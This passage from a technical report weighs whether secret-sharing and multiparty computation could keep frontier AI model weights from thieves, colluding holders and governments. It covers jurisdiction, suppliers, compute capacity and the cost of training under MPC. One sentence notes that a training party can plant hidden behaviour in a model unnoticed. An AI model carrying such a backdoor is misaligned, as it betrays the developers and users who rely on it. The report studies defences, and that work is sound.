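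A common way of saving storage would make collusion even easier. Two of the three pieces of each weight can be random numbers that the holders regenerate when needed from a seed short enough to write on a slip of paper. A holder could then give away one piece of every weight in the model by passing on the seed.

Collusion can also happen long after the holders agreed to cooperate, without the organisations themselves having planned it. One holder may buy another, or go bankrupt and sell its disks. An administrator may take a copy of one holder's shares when leaving, and later find an administrator at another holder to collude with.

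Nobody can undo the theft, because a developer can't cancel stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card. The developer can train a better model and wait for the stolen one to become obsolete, but the stolen model can still do harm in the meantime.

Cryptography can prove that holders calculated correctly, but not that they kept a secret. *Homomorphic Secret Sharing with Verifiable Evaluation* (Choudhuri, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which servers compute on shares and produce a short proof that anyone can check. The proof guarantees a correct result even if all the servers are corrupt, but secrecy still requires at least one honest server.

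### Replacing old shares

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) describes a partial remedy in which the holders regularly replace their shares with new ones for the same secret, so that a thief can't combine shares from different periods.

In the Shamir example, the line 7 + 30x gave three holders the shares 37, 67 and 97 modulo 101. To refresh them, the holders add a random line that passes through zero, say 45x. This line is the sum of random lines contributed by each holder, so no single holder chooses it. The new shares are 82, 56 and 30, and they still encode 7. If a thief stole the first holder's 37 last month and steals the second holder's 56 today, the line through those points gives 18 instead of 7.

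To refresh the shares of a trillion-weight model, each of three holders would have to send the other two about 17 terabytes. That takes a little over 20 minutes at 100 gigabits per second, so a weekly refresh would be practical.

Refreshing the shares works well against an outsider who breaks into one holder at a time, provided that the holders delete their old shares and backups. It doesn't help against holders who collude, because they can pool the shares they have today.

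### Making colluders traceable

*Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) addresses holders who sell their shares. Its scheme makes it possible to identify who sold a leaked share and prove it to a judge. The size of each share grows with the square of the secret's length. Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) reduced this to twice the secret's length, which would be tolerable even for a large model.

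Before tracing can start, someone has to get hold of the leaked shares, for example by posing as a buyer. Tracing applies to groups that are too small to rebuild the secret alone and must offer their shares to others. A group above the threshold can rebuild the weights and sell those instead. The rebuilt weights are the same whichever holders took part, so they don't identify anyone.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme meant to deter collusion by making each share holder worry that its partners will turn it in. Rebuilding the secret requires a calculation that is easy on one machine but, by assumption, infeasible to divide among several machines whose owners don't trust each other. Whoever performs it gets a proof of the collusion, which they can use to claim a reward from the others' deposits.

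This scheme seems hard to combine with a shared model, because it has to prevent holders from secretly using multiparty computation to learn about the secret, and the holders of a model need multiparty computation to run it. The deposits would also have to be very large. A holder that could make a billion dollars from a frontier model wouldn't worry much about losing a ten-million-dollar deposit. And a deposit wouldn't deter an intelligence agency, or two companies that trust each other enough to share the profits.

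### Where organisations already rely on non-collusion

*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft et al., 2009) describes a January 2008 auction in which Danish farmers used multiparty computation to trade the right to grow sugar beet. About 1,200 farmers stated how much they wanted to buy or sell at each of up to 4,000 prices, and the system had to find the price at which supply met demand. The bids revealed how profitable each farm was, so the farmers didn't want Danisco, the only company that bought their beets, to see them.

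Danisco, the beet growers' association, and the research project that had built the system each held shares. Any two of them could have read the bids by combining their shares. The calculation took about half an hour, even though it was mostly additions. Searching through 4,000 prices takes only about 12 comparisons, while a single token in LLaMA-7B takes hundreds of thousands of activation functions.

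The growers' association had a good reason not to help Danisco, since its own members would have lost money. Holders whose interests conflict this way are harder to find for a frontier model. Even two rival AI companies would have a reason to collude, because both would gain a valuable model by pooling their shares.

Prio, which Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced in 2017, collects statistics from many devices without revealing any one device's data. Each device splits each of its numbers into two shares and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the servers combine only the totals. The devices also send short proofs that their numbers are within the permitted range. Mozilla has used this approach to collect Firefox statistics, with the non-profit Internet Security Research Group running the second server.

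During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google used Prio to measure how well their exposure-notification apps worked, for example by counting how many phones had shown a warning. ISRG ran one of the two servers, and the National Cancer Institute, a US federal agency, ran the other. The servers did little more than add small numbers, which takes almost no communication when the numbers are secret-shared. The data about individual phones would have been worth little to a thief, so the operators had far less reason to collude than holders of a frontier model would.

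## Could the share holders be independent of a government that wants the weights?

A government can force holders to collude against their own interests. If it obtains three holders' shares by court order, it can combine them just as three conspirators could. The weights therefore stay secret only while no government, or group of cooperating governments, can direct more than t holders.

Researchers usually defend the assumption that share holders won't collude with ordinary companies in mind. *P²RAG* (2026), a paper on private document search, repeats a list of reasons from Microsoft, including that collusion may be physically impossible, too expensive, illegal, or against the parties' business interests. But a government can change the law, and a company has to obey a valid order even when it would rather not. Another reason on the list is that separate attackers who break into different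 systems may be unable to coordinate. A government that breaks into several holders' systems is a single attacker and doesn't have that problem.

### Five holders in five countries

Suppose five organisations hold Shamir shares with a threshold of two, so any three can rebuild the weights. They are in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Japan, and each obeys only its own government.

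Any three of these five governments could rebuild the weights together. One or two could not, but even one could stop the service, because at this threshold the holders can't multiply secret numbers unless all five take part.

Some of the 16 groups already work together closely. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada all belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, for example. A developer could make cooperation harder by choosing countries that don't trust one another, such as the United States, China, France, India and Switzerland:

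| Governments acting together | US, UK, Canada, France, Japan | US, China, France, India, Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 1 holder: can stop the service | 1 holder: can stop the service |
| European Union | 1: can stop it | 1: can stop it |
| Five Eyes | 3: can rebuild the weights | 1: can stop it |
| NATO | 4: can rebuild the weights | 2: can stop it |
| G7 | 5: can rebuild the weights | 2: can stop it |
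| BRICS | 0: can do neither | 2: can stop it |

None of these alliances includes three countries from the second set. This is an improvement, but three governments could still make a one-off deal. A government acting alone could also order its own holder to hand over a share and steal two more by hacking.

### Secrecy against availability

In the example, a thief needs shares from three holders, but a single government can shut the model down. With n holders and honest-majority Shamir sharing, rebuilding the weights takes t + 1 holders. Multiplication takes 2t + 1, so the service stops once n − 2t holders drop out.

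| Holders | Threshold | Holders needed to rebuild the weights | Holders needed to stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

For a fixed number of holders, raising the threshold makes theft harder and shutdown easier. If any three of five holders can rebuild the weights, a developer can improve availability without lowering the threshold by adding two holders, but this raises the number of groups of three that could rebuild the weights from 10 to 35.

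Simpler systems face the same trade-off. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes a way to collect statistics with two servers. Users' data stays private if either server is honest, but the results are guaranteed to be useful only if both are.

Stopping the service would not destroy the model. If one of five holders drops out, the remaining four can create new shares for a replacement without reassembling the weights. A government would have to destroy three holders' shares, including their backups, to make the weights unrecoverable.

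### A foreign server may not be outside a government's reach

The example assumed that each holder is subject to only one government, but many companies are subject to several. In 2018 the US Congress passed the CLOUD Act after an appeals court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to hand over customer data it stored in Ireland. The Act requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists 16 other countries that claim similar powers, including the United Kingdom, Canada and France.

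The CLOUD Act covers only certain kinds of provider, and a company that holds shares for one AI developer may not be one of them. Investigators also need a warrant to obtain the contents of customers' data, and a judge must find probable cause that the data contains evidence of a specific crime. A government that wanted the weights for its own use would therefore probably need a different law, such as an emergency power. But the Act shows that a holder can't put its shares beyond a government's reach just by storing them abroad.

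Who can get at the data matters more, and the law is unclear about this. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that the Act doesn't define those terms. According to Global Data Review (2019), US authorities can serve an order on a European company's American subsidiary, and the order can cover data held by the parent if the subsidiary controls it. A French share holder with an American office should therefore make sure that nobody in that office can retrieve its shares.

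In May 2026, members of the French parliament questioned the three largest American cloud companies under oath about such orders. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records their answers. Microsoft did not say yes or no when asked whether it would have to hand over data after losing every appeal. It said it challenges requests in court and had never disclosed data from a European public administration. Google said it complies with judges in the countries where it operates. Amazon called the question hypothetical and said a company can only hand over data it is technically able to access. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that Microsoft representative Anton Carniaux had also declined to guarantee under oath that French data would never go to the US government without French consent, though he said this had never happened.

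Amazon's argument helps share holders the most. A holder ordered to produce the weights can truthfully say it doesn't have them, much as a messaging company can say it has no readable messages. The government can still force the holder to hand over its share, but that share reveals nothing until the government gets two more.

The other holders may never find out about a government's request. Carniaux said Microsoft must ask US authorities for permission before telling a customer about a request. Google said US law prevents it from giving details of orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so it publishes only a broad range, such as 0 to 500.

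Such orders could also undermine regular share replacement, which works only if holders delete their old shares. The CLOUD Act covers preserving and backing up data as well as disclosing it. If courts in three countries made their holders preserve shares from the same week, the governments could combine those shares years later.

### What independence would require

The collusion threshold applies to suppliers as well as holders. With five holders and a threshold of two, no company or person should have access to more than two holders' shares. The holders would therefore need at least three separate suppliers for anything that could expose their shares.

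| What the holders might have in common | How a government could use it | What independence would require |
|---|---|---|
| Legal control | Order a parent company to collect its subsidiaries' shares | Separate owners, and no foreign office with access to the shares |
| Staff | Compel or recruit an administrator who works for several holders | Separate administrators, each in their holder's own country |
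| Data centres | Seize several holders' machines in one raid | No more than two holders in reach of the same landlord or police force |
| Software | Order the developer to send out an update that leaks the shares | Separate review of every update, and preferably separately written programs |
| Hardware | Order a manufacturer to weaken its chips | At least three manufacturers under different governments |

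If the French and Swiss holders in the second set of countries rent their servers from American cloud companies, the US government may be able to reach three holders, including the one in the United States, without asking France or Switzerland for help. This mistake would be easy to make. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the French hearing, put the three American companies' share of the European cloud market at 70%.

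France has tried to put American cloud technology under French legal control. The French companies Orange and Capgemini set up a cloud service called Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology but has no physical connection to Microsoft's public cloud. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, uses Google's technology and gives Google an observer's seat without a vote or a veto. Google says that getting S3NS working and approved for sensitive data took five years. Both services would make it harder for the US government to reach a share holder through the courts, but they still depend on software written by American companies.

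### Why one developer's software matters so much

If one developer writes and updates the program for all five holders, the guarantee depends on that developer. A few extra lines of code could make each holder's server send its shares to an outside address. A government would then need one order in the developer's country instead of three orders in three countries. Someone who stole the developer's passwords could add the same code.

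Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust*, describe a simple version of this mistake, in which a developer spreads a system over several cloud companies but keeps administrative control of all the servers. They found a similar problem at companies that protect cryptocurrency by splitting each customer's signing key between several secure devices. One company installs and maintains all the devices, and the customer cannot check that it set them up honestly.

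One solution is to make the software auditable. Each server uses secure hardware to prove which program it is running, and the servers keep a permanent public record of every version. Outsiders can then inspect the published code and check that every server is using it. This leaves proof of a bad update but doesn't prevent one.

Reviewing an update after it is installed may be too late for model weights, which could leak before anyone read the update. Holders would therefore have to inspect each update before installing it, and be free to refuse it. Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives only limited protection against a dishonest developer, who could hide a flaw that reviewers miss. They suggest that developers of highly sensitive systems consider giving up the ability to send updates, but then those developers could not fix security bugs.

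The holders would be safer using separately written programs, which can work together as long as they exchange the same kinds of messages and do the same arithmetic. With a threshold of two, three independently written programs would be enough to keep a flaw in any one of them from exposing more than two holders.

Using independent share holders would make the service much harder to run. The Internet Security Research Group, which ran servers that collected statistics using Prio, had to test and debug its system with organisations that released software in different ways. Dauterman and colleagues also mention a system in which Meta and an advertiser compute jointly on private data. Adding a new advertiser to it initially took months. A shared frontier model would need far more complicated software, and its developer would want to update it often.

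Chips present a similar problem, with fewer manufacturers to choose from. A dishonest manufacturer could weaken the random-number generator in its chips so that it could predict the numbers. Anyone who could predict them and had recorded the holders' messages could then remove the masks that hide the secret values. Holders can protect themselves against this fairly easily by mixing random numbers from several sources, but other hidden flaws are harder to rule out. *P²RAG* notes that Signal, the messaging service, uses secure chips from different platforms in its system for recovering users' data, so that it doesn't have to trust a single manufacturer.

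### Close together but under different governments

Holders in rival countries would usually be far apart, so a large model could take minutes to produce each token.

*Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (Liu, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the parties build small, separately staffed data centres in different buildings on the same city block. A 150-metre fibre-optic cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, and light takes about a microsecond to travel 200 metres. The paper optimistically estimates that moving from long-distance links to a well-designed local network could make such systems up to a thousand times as fast.

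Liu and colleagues reject the easier option of putting every party in one company's data centre. A dishonest employee there could read all the parties' memory, and if everyone trusted the company, they wouldn't need MPC. Separate buildings solve this problem, but one government could still raid them all. They suggest that parties who distrust each other's governments could build data centres on either side of a national border.

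Around Basel, where France, Germany and Switzerland meet, three holders could set up within about ten kilometres of one another, each in a different country. Messages between them would take only about as long as messages within a single data centre. But any two of the three could rebuild the weights, and France and Germany are both in the European Union. No location is close to all of the United States, China, France, India and Switzerland.

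A treaty could help keep the holders independent where their location doesn't. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg has agreed to treat the premises much like an embassy. Five countries could put their holders' machines in one city on similar terms, but this would work only as long as the host government kept its promise. Liu and colleagues also propose protective cages that would erase a server's memory if someone broke in, but leave their design to future work. The holders would need backups in their own countries so that a raid didn't destroy the model.

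### Who has enough computing capacity?

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The memo, published by an AI governance group at Oxford, gives these figures for October 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chips:

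| Country or group | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 |
| China | 231,000 |
| G7 without the United States | 79,000 |

Adding holders doesn't reduce each one's work, because every holder has to do its part of every multiplication. With Shamir sharing, each holder needs about 64 short multiplications on an AI chip for every multiplication in the plaintext model, because the shortcut that reduced this to 36 doesn't work modulo a prime.

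If a service needed 1,000 H100s to run in plaintext, and arithmetic was most of its work, each holder would need about 64,000 H100s. That is 6% of the American total and 28% of the Chinese total, but 81% of the total for the other six G7 countries combined. At that size, France and Japan couldn't both host a holder. Packed secret sharing would reduce the work, but it would also lower the threshold.

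A smaller service would be much more realistic. Jupiter, a public supercomputer in Germany, has 24,000 GPUs. By the same estimate, that is enough for one holder's part in a service that would need about 375 GPUs in plaintext. Abecassis and colleagues also expect the EU to have five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Europe could then support several holders, though most would be subject to EU law.

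These countries would still depend on American technology because, as Abecassis and colleagues note, getting enough computing power in practice means getting American GPUs. If the US government blocked sales, holders abroad could keep using the chips they had, but they would struggle to replace them or run larger models. Export controls could therefore limit or eventually stop the service, though they wouldn't reveal the weights.

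### Does spreading a model across countries defeat coercion?

Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code*, an essay on a personal blog, sets out the case that the share holders could be independent of such a government. If thousands of people in different countries have a model's weights and run it together, no government can seize a central server or force one company to turn the model off. Gretzinger thinks this already works for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

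This argument doesn't apply well to secret sharing. An open model is hard to turn off because everyone can have a complete copy, which also means its weights aren't secret. A secret-shared model has no complete copies, so it is harder to steal but easier to turn off. In the five-holder example, Gretzinger's network would still run after losing four countries, while the secret-shared service would stop after losing one.

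Gretzinger argues that distribution doesn't free new frontier models from government control, because developers train them on many thousands of advanced chips in one place. A government with authority over that place could demand the weights before anyone divided them into shares. He adds that people who own a model together still have to agree on how to use it, and that such groups tend to deadlock or fall under the control of a small minority.

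A government that controls chips and electricity can slow or stop the service, but to read the weights it has to get shares from more than t holders, through legal orders, hacking or a common supplier. Spreading the holders across countries makes that harder, since one court order is no longer enough. But it offers much less protection against the United States than the holders' locations would suggest, because American companies supply so much of the cloud capacity, software and hardware.

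### Proposals for jointly owned frontier models

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized economies, which they call "bridge powers", develop frontier models together to avoid depending on the United States or China. They cite the European physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft manufacturer Airbus as precedents. The members would pool computing capacity, researchers and data, and do much of the work at a few core facilities. The partnership would try to avoid using computers in other countries or computers owned by foreign companies.

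The memo leaves the members to decide whether to license the models, run them through a central organisation, release them openly, or combine these options. It does not specify cryptographic sharing of the weights. It mentions a French and British collaboration on federated learning, in which each country trains on its own data without sharing it. In ordinary federated learning, every participant works with a readable copy of the model, so this would protect the data but not the weights.

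Under a central organisation, the country hosting the main facility could seize the plaintext weights. Abecassis and colleagues rely on politics to prevent abuse, arguing that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold the technology from others. Secret sharing would add a technical barrier, because a host government would need several other members to cooperate to get the weights.

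It would also make the partnership slower to act. Abecassis and colleagues want appointed leaders to make quick decisions without waiting for every government to agree, and they want members to have guaranteed access to the models. Five holders with a threshold of two would let any member cut off all the others. With seven holders and the same threshold, the service could keep running if two members left, but the partnership would have to find two more countries with enough chips, and any three of the seven could still take the weights.

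## Could a frontier model be trained without anyone ever holding its weights?

Nobody could train a frontier model with today's protocols without someone holding its weights. The largest model that researchers appear to have trained from scratch under multiparty computation (MPC) has a little over 100 million weights, about a ten-thousandth as many as Mistral Large 4. At the overheads measured so far, a frontier training run would take about 200 years.

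This is a more serious obstacle than the slowness of running a shared model. If the developer trains in plaintext instead, everyone has to trust that it deleted every copy afterwards, and a training run produces many. Developers save checkpoints, which contain the weights and everything else they need to resume training after a hardware failure. A checkpoint of a model the size of Mistral Large 4 takes up about 15 terabytes, and saving one every hour for 72 days would produce about 1,700 of them. Engineers make more copies to test the model as it learns. The finished weights alone take up 2.1 terabytes, which fits on a portable disk.

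### What a training step adds

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, 3. For an input of 2, it predicts 6, but the right answer is 10, so the error is −4. Multiplying the error by the input gives the gradient, −8. To update the weight, the developer multiplies the gradient by a small learning rate, say 0.1, and subtracts the result from the weight, which becomes 3.8. For the same input, the model now predicts 7.6.

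Share holders can do all of this on shares. The prediction and the gradient each take one multiplication of two secrets, so the holders exchange messages to compute them. They can subtract the right answer, apply the learning rate and update the weight without exchanging messages, except for truncation.

The backward pass carries the error from the last layer to the first. For each matrix product in the forward pass, it needs two more, one to compute the change to the weights and one to pass the error to the previous layer. A training step therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The weights also change at every step, so the holders can't reuse one masked copy of each weight matrix, as they can when they only run the model.

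The backward pass also needs the derivative of every function in the model. Some derivatives take little extra work, such as that of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its derivative is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and the parties have already compared each input with zero in the forward pass. *Orca* (Jawalkar, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reuses the result. Smoother functions such as GeLU need a second polynomial for the derivative.

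The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, is a bigger problem. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so the holders have to compute a division and a square root for every weight at every step. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran Adam under MPC for a small add-on to a language model. With the settings the paper describes, the add-on has about 131,000 weights, and each update took 3.3 gigabytes of traffic per party, or 25 kilobytes per weight. At that rate, each party would send about 25 petabytes to update a trillion-weight model once.

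A developer could use an optimiser that suits MPC better. Simple gradient descent, as in the one-weight example, needs no division, though it usually trains language models less well. Muon, which some developers have used for very large models, consists mostly of matrix products. The optimiser's traffic also depends heavily on the details. When *SecP-Tuning* updated all the weights of a language model under MPC, it came to only about 54 bytes per weight.

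### Errors that don't go away

A rounding error while a model is running affects one answer. During training it can change the weights, which then affect every later step.

Xie and colleagues keep 16 binary digits after the point, so the smallest positive number they can store is about 0.000015. In one of their tests, 91% of Adam's averages of squared gradients were smaller than that and would have become zero, making the next update far too large. They avoid this by first scaling up the gradients by a publicly known constant.

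Very small updates cause a similar problem. If an update is 0.3 of the smallest unit, ordinary rounding discards it, and the weight never changes. Stochastic rounding instead rounds it up to a whole unit at random in 30% of cases, so the updates are right on average. Jawalkar and colleagues point out that earlier MPC training systems did this with insecure protocols, and they describe theirs as the first secure one.

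Deeper models need more precision. *CryptGPU* (2021), which describes a three-party system for training image classifiers on GPUs, reports how far a model's outputs differed from their plaintext values. With 12 to 14 binary digits after the point, the error was around 1% for a fairly shallow network and almost 5% for one with 50 layers. With 20 digits, it was under 0.02%. These figures are for a single forward pass, and errors are likely to be larger in training, according to the paper.

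The truncation shortcut described earlier, in which each party drops digits from its own share, is also more dangerous in training. It occasionally fails, and in VeilTune a failure adds an error of about four billion. Xie and colleagues allow these failures but check whether any gradient is larger than 10. If one is, the parties multiply the whole update by a secret zero, so the step has no effect and neither party knows that it was skipped. In one run without this check, 38 corrupted steps left the model's accuracy at 52.7%, close to guessing, compared with 65.7% when the check was used.

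Discarding the steps in which truncation fails wouldn't work for a frontier model. The system discarded about 10% of steps when the training texts averaged 17 tokens, and half when they averaged 100, or about 3,200 tokens per step. A step in a frontier run processes millions of tokens, so practically every step would contain a failure. The holders would have to use exact truncation, which needs more communication.

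### The record from 2017 to 2024

In 2017, Payman Mohassel and Yupeng Zhang published SecureML, which trained linear models and small neural networks across two servers that each held one share of the data. QUOTIENT (2019) made two-party training more than 50 times as fast over long-distance links by adapting a method for training networks on small devices. Its accuracy was close to that of ordinary training on four of five datasets.

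Training was much slower with protection against parties that break the protocol's rules. *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020) trained a network of about 39,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Ten passes through 60,000 images took 16.5 hours, not counting preprocessing, and the network reached 98.08% accuracy. This protection matters in training because, as Jagielski and colleagues showed, a party can plant hidden behaviour in a model with little risk that the others will notice.

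*CryptGPU* gives the clearest comparison between training under MPC and in plaintext. Its three parties each used a server with one V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017, in the same Amazon cloud region. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on batches of 128 small images. One step took 11.3 seconds under MPC and 0.0099 seconds in plaintext, a slowdown of about 1,100 times. Across five combinations of model and dataset, the slowdown ranged from about 600 to 1,600 times, though the paper rounds it to 2,000.

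These were timings of single steps, not complete runs. *CryptGPU* projects that training AlexNet on 100,000 pictures would take about ten days, compared with more than a year for Falcon, an earlier system without GPUs. The GPUs' 16 gigabytes of memory already limited the system to 8 or 32 pictures at a time with VGG16, a larger image classifier.

Piranha, a two-party GPU system from 2022, trained a version of VGG16 with over 100 million weights, which seems to be the largest model anyone has trained from random starting weights under MPC. According to Jawalkar and colleagues, the run took 19.5 hours and 65 terabytes of traffic. The model learned to sort tiny pictures from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories. It got 55% right, compared with 67% after ordinary training, because Piranha used rough approximations to save time. Piranha also revealed some intermediate values to the parties.

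Marcel Keller and Ke Sun's system, also from 2022, followed ordinary training more closely but ran on CPUs. When Jawalkar and colleagues tested it on a network of 200,000 weights, one training step with 100 pictures took 28 minutes. Their own system, Orca, used two GPUs and function secret sharing to do the same step in 2.4 seconds. Orca trained the network to 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 45 minutes and reached 69% after 112 minutes. A small model trained accurately therefore did better than Piranha's much larger one, which was trained with rough approximations.

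The times reported by Jawalkar and colleagues leave out the work of the dealer, which has to supply new keys for every step. For the small neural network, each step used 11.5 gigabytes of keys. Delivering them over the test connection would take about ten seconds per step, so the 45-minute run would take more than three hours if the parties had to wait for their keys.

Jawalkar and colleagues report that successive systems cut the time to train a CIFAR-10 model from years to months, then weeks, then a day, and finally under an hour. But they estimate that training on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million larger pictures, would still take years. In 2012, AlexNet's inventors trained their model on ImageNet in under a week with two gaming GPUs.

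### Fine-tuning a language model

So far, researchers have used multiparty computation only to fine-tune language models, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Both of the main tests used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model with about 355 million weights.

*SecP-Tuning* measured the time to update all of a model's weights under MPC, using servers with A100 GPUs, a 3-gigabit-per-second link with a 0.8-millisecond delay, and texts of 512 tokens. The forward pass took 216 seconds, the backward pass 555 and the optimiser 21. The sum is 792 seconds, although the paper gives a total of 652. Each step required 971 gigabytes of traffic. Fine-tuning the model to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with much shorter texts, took 66 hours and 67 terabytes of traffic.

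*SecP-Tuning* doesn't change the model's weights. It learns 50 extra tokens' worth of numbers to put in front of each text, and finds them by trial and error instead of a backward pass. It also replaces softmax with an approximation that needs less communication. A step with 512 tokens took 55 seconds and 57 gigabytes of communication, and the film-review run took 8.8 hours. Accuracy on film reviews was slightly higher than with full fine-tuning, but the average over five tasks fell from 79.9% to 76.6%. The owner of the training data sees the model's outputs at each step and receives the learned numbers in plaintext. The method suits a customer with private data, but it can't produce a set of weights that nobody has seen.

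Revealing outputs during training is a serious leak. Xie and colleagues studied LoRA adapters, small matrices that a developer adds to a model and trains while the original weights stay fixed. In several earlier systems, the data owner saw some intermediate values or outputs but not the adapter itself. From the intermediate values for one batch of 32 examples, a data owner who followed the protocol could build a copy that gave the same answer as the real adapter on 99.2% of test inputs. If the data owner saw only the output scores, the copy matched on about 94%.

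VeilTune runs the whole training step on secret shares, including the backward pass and the Adam optimizer's update. Xie and colleagues believe it is the first system to do this for a pretrained language model. They trained an adapter for the last eight of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers, using two A100 servers and a trusted dealer. On film reviews, each step took 59.6 seconds over a fast local network and generated 25.9 gigabytes of traffic per party. Over a slower link with a 40-millisecond round trip, a step took 11 minutes. After a 2.5-hour run, the adapter reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% in plaintext.

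That run used only 32 training sentences, which the parties processed 150 times. The original model was public, so each party could multiply its shares by known weights without sending messages, which saved a lot of work. At the end, the parties revealed the adapter to its owner.

| Source | Model | Weights trained | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* | Digit classifier, from scratch | 39,000 | 16.5 hours | 98.1% |
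| *CryptGPU* | AlexNet, from scratch | Under 61 million | 10 days (projected) | – |
| Piranha, as reported by Jawalkar and colleagues | VGG16, from scratch | Over 100 million | 19.5 hours | 55% |
| Jawalkar and colleagues (Orca) | Small picture classifier, from scratch | 200,000 | 45 minutes | 59.6% |
| *SecP-Tuning*, full fine-tuning | RoBERTa-large, already trained | 355 million | 66 hours | 87.8% |
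| Xie and colleagues (VeilTune) | Adapter for public RoBERTa-large | 131,000 | 2.5 hours | 86.4% |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they aren't comparable between rows, except for the two CIFAR-10 runs and the two film-review runs.

A few groups have fine-tuned language models under homomorphic encryption instead. In a system by Rho and colleagues, as Xie and colleagues describe it, the data owner has the key to the adapter and can therefore read it. In another, PrivTuner, the data owner sees the output scores, which are enough to copy the adapter. Both systems protect one company's secrets from another, but at least one party can still obtain the trained weights.

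### How long would a frontier run take?

The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a model from 2025. A chip of the H100 class can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and training typically uses around 40% of that. A cluster of 200,000 such chips would therefore need about 72 days in plaintext. The rest of this estimate is simple multiplication, not a published forecast:

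| Overhead of MPC | Length of the run with 200,000 chips per holder | Chips each holder would need to finish in 72 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (one developer, plaintext) | 72 days | 200,000 |
| 100 times | 20 years | 20 million |
| 1,000 times | 200 years | 200 million |

In measurements, *CryptGPU* took 600 to 1,600 times as long as plaintext, which supports the last row. The slowdown could be smaller for a frontier model, because GPUs are more efficient with large matrices. But multiplication on shares alone can take each of three parties up to 72 times as much work as in plaintext, so an overall factor of 100 would leave little room for other overhead.

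Every holder would need its own cluster, so three holders would need 600,000 chips in total. Abecassis and colleagues put the combined capacity of the G7 countries other than the United States at 79,000 H100 equivalents in October 2025.

With 200,000 chips each and a 1,000-fold overhead, the holders could do the equivalent of 5 × 10²³ plaintext training operations in 72 days. That is slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A consortium with three of the world's largest clusters could therefore complete a training run of roughly GPT-3's size, although better training methods would make the resulting model more capable than GPT-3 was.

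Traffic could be as much of a problem as computing. A 60-layer model with a trillion weights would require sending about one gigabyte per token in a forward pass, as estimated in an earlier section. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would require sending about 30 trillion gigabytes for the forward passes alone. To do that in 20 years, the holders would need about 3,800 links of 100 gigabits per second running continuously. Holders in neighbouring buildings could install that many, but between continents the links would use about as much capacity as one of the largest undersea cables has. Huang and colleagues found that the volume of traffic drives the price of MPC in commercial clouds. At one cent per gigabyte, the forward-pass traffic would cost about $300 billion.

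Distance between the holders matters less in training than in answering users, because each training step processes millions of tokens together. VeilTune's training step takes 1,208 communication rounds for eight layers, not counting the optimiser, which would be about 9,000 for 60 layers. With a round trip of 100 milliseconds, the holders would spend 15 minutes per step waiting for messages. Over 200,000 steps, this would add nearly six years to a run that already takes 200 years. If the holders were in neighbouring buildings, it would add about two days.

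### Reinforcement learning and debugging

Developers now do a lot of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a program or another model scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model writes its attempts one token at a time, so reinforcement learning under MPC has the same delays as running a model under MPC.

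For a 60-layer model, those delays are at least 0.6 seconds per token in a single data centre and 56 seconds with holders 1,000 kilometres apart. An attempt of 10,000 tokens would take 1 hour 40 minutes in the first case and six and a half days in the second, even if computing took no time. Many attempts can run side by side, but the model needs to learn from one batch before it starts the next, so a thousand batches would take 69 days in one data centre and almost 18 years at 1,000 kilometres.

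The engineers would also have trouble diagnosing a failing run. In ordinary training, they track the model's performance and look inside it when something goes wrong, for example to find a layer whose values have become too large. They may then go back to an earlier checkpoint and change a setting. Share holders could still go back to earlier shares, and they could agree to reveal a single number per step, such as the average error, which would disclose very little about the weights. But they couldn't look at a layer's values without risking the kind of leak that Xie and colleagues demonstrated.

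MPC also introduces its own errors. When truncation failures left VeilTune's model performing close to chance, the researchers could compare it with a plaintext run of the same training. A consortium training a secret frontier model would have no such run, and might not be able to tell a cryptographic error from a bad learning rate. It could test on small models in plaintext first, as developers already do, but some problems appear only at full size.

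### The developer could simply train another copy

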